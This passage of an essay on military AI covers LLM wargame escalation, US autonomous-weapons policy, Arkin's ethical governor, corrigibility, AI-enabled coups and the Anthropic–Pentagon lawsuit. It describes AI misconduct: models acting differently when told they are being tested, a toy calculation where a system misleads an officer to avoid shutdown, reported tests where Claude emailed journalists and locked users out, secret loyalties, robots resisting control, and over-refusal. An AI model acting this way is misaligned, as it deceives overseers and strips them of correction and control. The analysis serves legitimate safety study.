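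Payne's rates look far higher partly because they are per game. His games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2 percent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in 28 percent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28). The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's broader count, the deadlines and every game having a winner. A model may well be more reckless when playing a strategy game than when advising a president.

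The answers were also unstable. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent they recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The average rate was 31 percent when the models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies, but a difference caused by language is harder to justify. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in the same nuclear game in different languages, and Jensen and colleagues report that some of them recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

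Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with people doing the same tasks. Payne reports that in an earlier wargame between the United States and China, which did include this comparison, the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so bad advice is a more immediate danger than a model that launches missiles.

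### American rules and the ASIMOV programme

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service dates to November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines to make failures of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons less likely and less harmful. It requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve every attack.

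On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The Pentagon must also review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command (Small Wars Journal, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline for the update in early September, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December.

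The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that senators were working on their own rules. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes the latest steps.

The directive covers weapon systems, which on an ordinary reading don't include a program that writes target lists. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing this gap by treating the software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security argues instead for sharpening the existing definitions. CSIS's argument is stronger for general-purpose models, since the most important choice may come before any weapon is involved.

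The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has tried to find out how to tell whether an autonomous system is fit for such work. Its programme Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) aims to measure how ethically difficult a planned use is and how ready a system is for it, according to DARPA's *ASIMOV*. Using a drone to hunt warships on the open sea would presumably rate as easier than using one to hunt snipers in a market town. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* compares the intended scale to Technology Readiness Levels, a widely used measure of a technology's maturity.

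Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* points out that ASIMOV develops benchmarks, not autonomous systems or their algorithms. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, each for a different approach. Keller says the programme runs for 24 months in two phases, so it may be nearly over. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results or a total budget. A readiness score would be useful, but scoring proportionality would be difficult because experts themselves disagree about the right answers.

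### Where a governor would go

Arkin's governor can be simple because it can check every shot at a single point. A planning model, by contrast, produces text, and a harmful sentence can look like a harmless one. If a model read 400 intelligence reports about a town and listed 30 buildings to attack, a governor could compare each building with a map of hospitals, schools and heritage sites. This check would be well worth doing and would probably have prevented some of the attacks on protected sites in Li's experiment.

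But many of the governor's facts would come from the model it was supposed to check. If the model relied on an old report and listed a school as a barracks, and the map was out of date too, the governor would apply no prohibition. Arkin's drone can also misidentify a building, but an operator can at least look at the camera image. To find the model's mistake, somebody would have to go back through the reports.

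The governor might not catch an omission. If the model's summary left out that families were sheltering in a cellar, the governor would have no forbidden proposal to block, but an officer would misjudge the harm. The 30 attacks might also each be proportionate but together cut off the town's water.

Engineers could keep a second governor on the weapon. It would still block a missile aimed at a mapped hospital, whatever the plan contained, but it would rely on a target label and a military necessity rating that the planning model might have supplied. In Arkin's simulations, raising a target's necessity from 2 to 3 raises the permitted collateral damage from low to medium. If the model supplied the higher rating and an officer accepted it without much thought, the officer would loosen the governor's limits without overriding anything.

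The officer who reviews the list is therefore the most important check. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are mistakes. If reviewers catch three-quarters of them, five mistaken attacks go ahead. If reviewers rush and catch only half, ten go ahead. An army that shortens the review to gain speed may lose much of the protection that human approval was supposed to provide.

### Reading rules and testing behavior

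An officer can read Arkin's rule on cultural property and see that it would not cover a funeral in an open field. Researchers can't find such gaps in a language model by reading its billions of parameters, so they have to test what it does, and the tests can mislead them.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a leader deciding whether to start a war. The forecasts they were given varied in the probability of success, domestic support, civilian and military victims, and economic cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, the model was also told, in one extra sentence, that it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness to start the war fell from 20.72 to 7.29 on a 100-point scale, and it fell for every model.

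The extra sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the answer. It was the probability of success for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, and civilian victims for 12 of them with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support; they didn't consistently give more weight to civilians. Chupilkin doesn't claim that any model was deceiving the tester, and the sentence may instead have hinted at the desired answer. Either way, an army that included such a sentence in its tests would be misled about how the model behaves without it.

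Changing a model after testing can also affect how lawfully it behaves. Engineers often store a model's parameters less precisely so that it fits on a small computer. When Li and colleagues reduced Llama 3.2 from 16 bits per parameter to 4, its share of lawful decisions fell from 31.0 to 7.5 percent. An army would therefore have to repeat its legal tests on the exact version it planned to use.

Trained behavior has an advantage in situations that nobody wrote a rule for, such as the funeral in the field. The best model in Li's experiment mentioned nine in ten legal constraints. Li and colleagues also found that models broke the law less often when they reasoned step by step before deciding. Officers can read that reasoning, although, as Chupilkin notes, a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer.

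Designers could combine the two methods by using a language model to look for reasons not to attack and fixed rules to turn each reason into a prohibition. If the model could add prohibitions but never remove them, the robot would be no more permissive than Arkin's original design even if the model failed to recognize a funeral. The robot would refuse lawful attacks more often, and enemies might learn to stage funerals to prevent attacks, but officers could still read every rule that permitted it to fire.

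### Weapons that fire are mostly still narrow

One argument for keeping the fields apart is that none of the general-purpose systems described here fires a weapon. There are practical reasons for this. Li and colleagues ran their small models on a gaming laptop, where the models averaged 17 to 31 seconds per decision. Even the compressed versions met a five-second limit in fewer than 15 percent of scenarios, and they made much worse decisions. Larger models usually run in data centers, which a drone can't reach once jamming cuts its link. A program that only recognises tanks is faster, cheaper and easier to test.

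This is a good defence of the original exclusion, which was about battlefield robots, but it would be a much weaker reason to ignore military AI in general. A language model could propose a gas station as a target, a hurried officer could approve it, and a drone as narrow as the one in Zaporizhzhia could carry out the attack. Improving the drone's software would not correct a bad reason for choosing the gas station.

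The planning models aren't AGI either, and none of these experiments shows one secretly pursuing its own aims. But AGI safety researchers already study general-purpose models that behave differently when tested or break rules they can state. The Pentagon is buying models from the same companies, and its dispute with Anthropic is partly about what it may use them for.

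## Whether a military machine should refuse an unlawful order

Arkin designed his ethical governor to block some of the shots that the robot's own army wants to take. A robot that refused a commander's order to fire on protected civilians would be working as designed. AGI safety researchers are warier of disobedient machines, because a system that overrules people whenever its calculations favor a different action is close to what they fear most. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since a machine can refuse an order without taking control away from anyone.

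### Why AGI safety wants machines that accept correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such a system lets its programmers change it or switch it off, and preferably helps them. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells somebody. Any new program it creates must be corrigible too.

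They value this because programmers are unlikely to specify a complicated goal correctly the first time and will need to try again. But a system pursuing the wrong goal has a reason to prevent the correction, since it would be less likely to achieve its current goal if the programmers replaced it.

A shutdown button doesn't easily solve this. Suppose a military planning system scores 10 points for finishing a plan and *c* points for shutting down when an officer presses the button, which the officer has a 50 percent chance of doing. By writing a misleadingly cheerful report, the system could cut that chance to 10 percent, at a cost of 1 point from the finished plan. Its expected scores are

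honest report: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* = 5 + 0.5*c*

misleading report: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*

so misleading the officer pays whenever *c* is below 7.75. A very large *c* causes the opposite problem. If the system could spend the same point on alarming the officer, and so raise the chance of a shutdown to 90 percent, it would do so whenever *c* was above 10.25. Soares and colleagues point out that such a system might do harm on purpose to get itself switched off. Setting *c* at exactly 10 removes both temptations, but then the system gains nothing from a working button and has no reason to repair a broken one. They found no scheme that met all their requirements.

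None of this matters much for Arkin's drone. Soares and colleagues say that a simple machine is easy to stop with a button, and that problems arise only when a machine can consider disabling the button or persuading people not to press it. Still, they would probably object to using the governor as a model for more intelligent machines. They compare adding penalties to a badly motivated system with fitting a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. The governor restrains its controller in a similar way, which is acceptable only because the controller never searches for ways to get around it.

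In a paper for a machine ethics workshop, Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than specifying everything people value. That neutrality is attractive when people disagree about values, but it also means that a corrigible machine could be as useful to a dictator as to anyone else.

### The soldier's duty to disobey

Armies depend on obedience too, but the law requires soldiers to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that any reasonable person would recognise as criminal. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful. In doubtful cases, soldiers are mostly expected to obey. American military law presumes that orders are lawful, and a soldier who disobeys one takes the risk of being wrong.

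In October 1956 an Israeli border police commander ordered his men to shoot anyone who broke a new curfew. Many Arab villagers were out in the fields and hadn't heard about it. At Kafr Qasim the police killed nearly fifty people as they came home. Officers in some neighbouring villages had received the same order but let people through. An Israeli court convicted several of the men who had obeyed. One of the judges, Benjamin Halevy, wrote that a "black flag" flies over such an order.

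The word "manifestly" would be at least as important for a machine as for a soldier. Suppose one order in 1,000 is criminal, and a robot recognises 90 percent of criminal orders but also wrongly refuses 1 percent of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would correctly refuse nine and wrongly refuse about 100. A commander who knew this would stop taking its refusals seriously. If the robot refused only flagrantly criminal orders, it would miss more crimes, but people would have better reason to heed its refusals.

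### The 2007 survey

Arkin's group surveyed people about this online in the first stage of his Army project. *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, by Moshkina and Arkin, reports the results of the survey, which closed in October 2007. The researchers advertised it in robotics newsletters, at conferences, in online discussion groups and through articles in magazines such as the *Economist*. They also emailed 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, 13 of whom responded. Of the 517 people who took part, 430 gave sufficiently complete answers.

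| | Robot may refuse an unethical order | Robot may not | Robots need higher ethical standards than soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 59% | 25% | 66% |
| Robotics researchers | 56% | 26% | 67% |
| Military experience | 60% | 27% | 58% |
| Policymaking experience | 49% | 36% | 62% |
| General public | 65% | 22% | 70% |

Only 2 percent of all respondents would have accepted lower standards for robots. Moshkina and Arkin also asked whether it was acceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life within the laws of war, in open warfare and in covert operations, each at home and abroad. On average across those four situations, 56 percent said no and 33 percent said yes.

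The respondents were not a representative sample. They chose to take part, 54 percent had done robotics research and 89 percent were men, so the results are a much weaker guide to public opinion than the nine-country survey of 2026. Many of those who quit the survey did so when they reached the questions about where it might be acceptable to use soldiers and robots. Moshkina and Arkin attribute this to discomfort with the subject. If they are right, the remaining sample was probably too favourable to armed robots.

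They conclude from the 59 percent that people may care more about a robot behaving ethically than about keeping it under human control. That seems to go too far. The question didn't specify what the robot would do when it refused, and a respondent who pictured it simply not firing had no reason to think anybody would lose control of it. Besides, people who don't want killing robots at all give up very little by letting them refuse.

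### Withholding fire, reporting and resisting

In March 1968 the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson came upon American soldiers murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. He took no part in the killing and reported it to his superiors. He also landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to open fire on the Americans if they attacked. A robot could likewise withhold its fire, report a violation or resist human control. People call all three "refusal", but they raise very different problems.

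A corrigible machine can refuse to fire, because corrigibility requires it to accept correction but doesn't require it to carry out every task. A robot that won't shoot, but lets its operator switch it off, bring it home and rewrite its rules, meets all of Soares and colleagues' requirements. Not shooting may still do harm, for instance if the robot abandons soldiers who are relying on it. Refusing is incompatible with corrigibility when the order is itself a correction. A robot resists control if it ignores a commander's order to cease fire, or if it won't hand over to another operator because it predicts that the operator will commit a crime.

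Reporting is also compatible as long as people have decided in advance what the machine reports and to whom. A robot that sends every blocked order to a military lawyer is following its designers' instructions, and they can change the arrangement if it produces false accusations. Letting the machine choose the recipient is riskier. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes responded to apparent wrongdoing by emailing journalists or the police, and sometimes locked users out of their computer systems. The testers had given it broad access and told it to act boldly. An email might only embarrass an innocent person, but locking people out keeps them from correcting a mistake.

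Resisting human control conflicts with corrigibility, even when the machine is right. Thompson was right, and the Army eventually gave him a medal. A robot equally willing to threaten American soldiers but with worse vision might see them firing at men in civilian clothes, miss that the men were armed, and kill its own side. People couldn't reliably tell in advance which kind of robot they had. A badly designed machine could also give the same reason for resisting as a good one, namely that its operators were about to do something terrible.

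Arkin's governor only withholds the robot's fire and reports. It does not stop anyone else from firing, and if two authorised people override it, the robot fires and the system reports them. In this respect it is fully corrigible, perhaps more than is desirable.

If a corrigible robot refuses an order, an army can use the override, or it can rewrite the robot's rules and give the order again. It can imprison a soldier who disobeys, but it can't rewrite his conscience. The robot's refusal therefore protects civilians only as long as the people who control its rules don't change them, which is a good reason for Arkin's requirement of two keys to change the long-term rules.

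### Obedient machines and the seizure of power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what might happen without such protection. People who want to seize power illegally have always needed help from many others, some of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. In August 1991, Soviet special forces officers declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials and obeyed whoever was at the top, a would-be dictator would need help from far fewer people.

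Replacing officers who might refuse orders with machines that always obey could make a coup much easier. Suppose a coup needs 200 officers, each with an independent 2 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them cooperate is about 2 percent (0.98²⁰⁰). If obedient machines replaced all but ten, the chance would be about 82 percent (0.98¹⁰). These figures exaggerate the protection human officers provide, because real officers watch what the others do and a coup can survive a few refusals. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese government replaced him and the army cleared the city.

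Soldiers who disobey aren't always on the side of the law. Chile's armed forces overthrew an elected president in 1973, and machines that answered only to the civilian government might have stopped them. Obedience to the government protects a country against its generals, but not against a president who loses an election and orders the army to keep him in office. Davidson and his co-authors propose rules against both dangers. AI systems would refuse to help with coups, armed forces would buy AI from several developers, and nobody would control enough military AI to take over alone. They also warn that someone could secretly train a system to be loyal to a particular person, which would make its apparent respect for the rules worthless.

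Anthropic has adopted part of this idea. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how it wants the model to behave, the company compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But it also asks Claude not to use deception or sabotage to escape human oversight.

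Robots are also more likely than soldiers to all refuse at once, because an army may run thousands of copies of the same program. If 1,000 soldiers each had an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly refusing a lawful order, about ten would refuse and the rest could carry on. If 1,000 robots had the same software and the same information, there might be a 99 percent chance that none refused and a 1 percent chance that all did. An enemy who learned how to make a lawful order look criminal could stop the whole force. Using systems from several developers would reduce both this danger and the danger of a coup.

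### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a more general rule, that AI agents should refuse to break important laws even when the person they work for orders them to. They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that is loyal to its employer and will commit any crime for them. They would give such agents legal duties without making them legal persons with rights of their own. They consider the requirement most urgent for agents that exercise government power.

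Having a military robot follow the laws of war is appealing because those laws already exist, most states have accepted them, and the robot wouldn't need a moral theory of its own. Building such a robot would also be much less presumptuous than building one that acted on its maker's idea of justice. Arkin chose the laws of war as the basis for the governor for much the same reasons.

A government can change the law, so a law-following machine would give little protection under a regime that had made persecution legal, unless the machine's designers gave priority to international law or to a constitution that the regime couldn't easily amend. The law is also often least clear when it matters most. During a disputed election, two people may both claim to be president and both have lawyers who support them. The machine would have to choose between them or do nothing, and doing nothing could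 decide the outcome.

A model might also obey the law only when it detects a test, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* calls "performative compliance". In Chupilkin's experiment, one sentence about testing made every model less willing to start a war. This suggests that the worry is reasonable even if no model intends to deceive anyone.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A law-following model ought to suit a customer such as the Pentagon, which wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for anything lawful. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts their dispute in detail. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass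 surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law wasn't written for the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

The dispute was therefore about uses that might well be lawful. American policy permits autonomous weapons, and a model that refused only unlawful orders might have accepted both jobs. Claude itself had not refused an order in battle. The restrictions were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them or seeing how the Pentagon used the model. The closest thing to a refusal by the machine happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, where the commercial version of Claude rejected some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

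On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, not private companies, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

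Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3 under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers, according to the court | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by anyone, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
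| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The two courts disagreed, however, about why the Pentagon had acted. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the appeals ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work.

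On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

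### The developer as a security risk

The security argument that the appeals court accepted doesn't depend on Anthropic having bad intentions. Put in order, it is:

1. A developer decides through training what a model will and won't do, and its customers can't fully check the result.
2. The military needs new versions, because it can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber", as the court put it.
3. Each new version is an opportunity for the developer to make the model refuse some military task.
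4. Anthropic objects to certain tasks that the Pentagon considers lawful and necessary.
5. A future version of Claude might therefore fail when the military is relying on it.

The Pentagon at first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it in the middle of an operation. Lin found that it couldn't, because a deployed model doesn't change, Anthropic has no access to it, and the Pentagon and its contractors test every new version before approving it. The government then concentrated on future updates.

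That version of the argument is more plausible, but its first three steps apply to every AI developer. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Only the fourth step is specific to Anthropic, and an open refusal to sign a contract is poor evidence that a company would secretly tamper with its product, since a saboteur would have had more reason to sign. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

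A model that refused a task openly, rather than secretly, could also leave soldiers without help. But the Pentagon could discover an open refusal in testing and buy another product. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this point in court. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and possibly being labeled a supply risk. Developers in that position would have a strong reason not to train military models to refuse anything, even a request to help with a coup.

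Even so, the Pentagon's general worry is sound. A test can miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances, and an army shouldn't have to trust a company's word about what its model was trained to do. Davidson and his co-authors have the same worry about secret loyalties. Somebody independent of the developer needs to be able to look for hidden instructions, whether they tell the model to refuse a lawful strike or to obey a would-be dictator.

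The dispute also exposes a gap in the idea of corrigibility, because a machine can accept every correction from one group and still be outside the control of others. Soares and colleagues write about "the programmers" as if one group built the system, ran it and knew what it was for. With Claude, one company trained the model, contractors installed it, officers used it and judges argued over who could set its limits. Because Anthropic lacks access to deployed models, it cannot interfere with the Pentagon's use of them, but the people who know the model best also cannot repair it directly.

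It would help to treat corrections differently according to their effect. Any responsible officer should be able to stop a machine or tighten its rules at once, because a mistake in that direction usually does less damage. Loosening the rules should require agreement from people who don't all answer to the same superior. Arkin's override only partly meets this requirement, because the two people who must approve it may both report to the commander who wants to fire.
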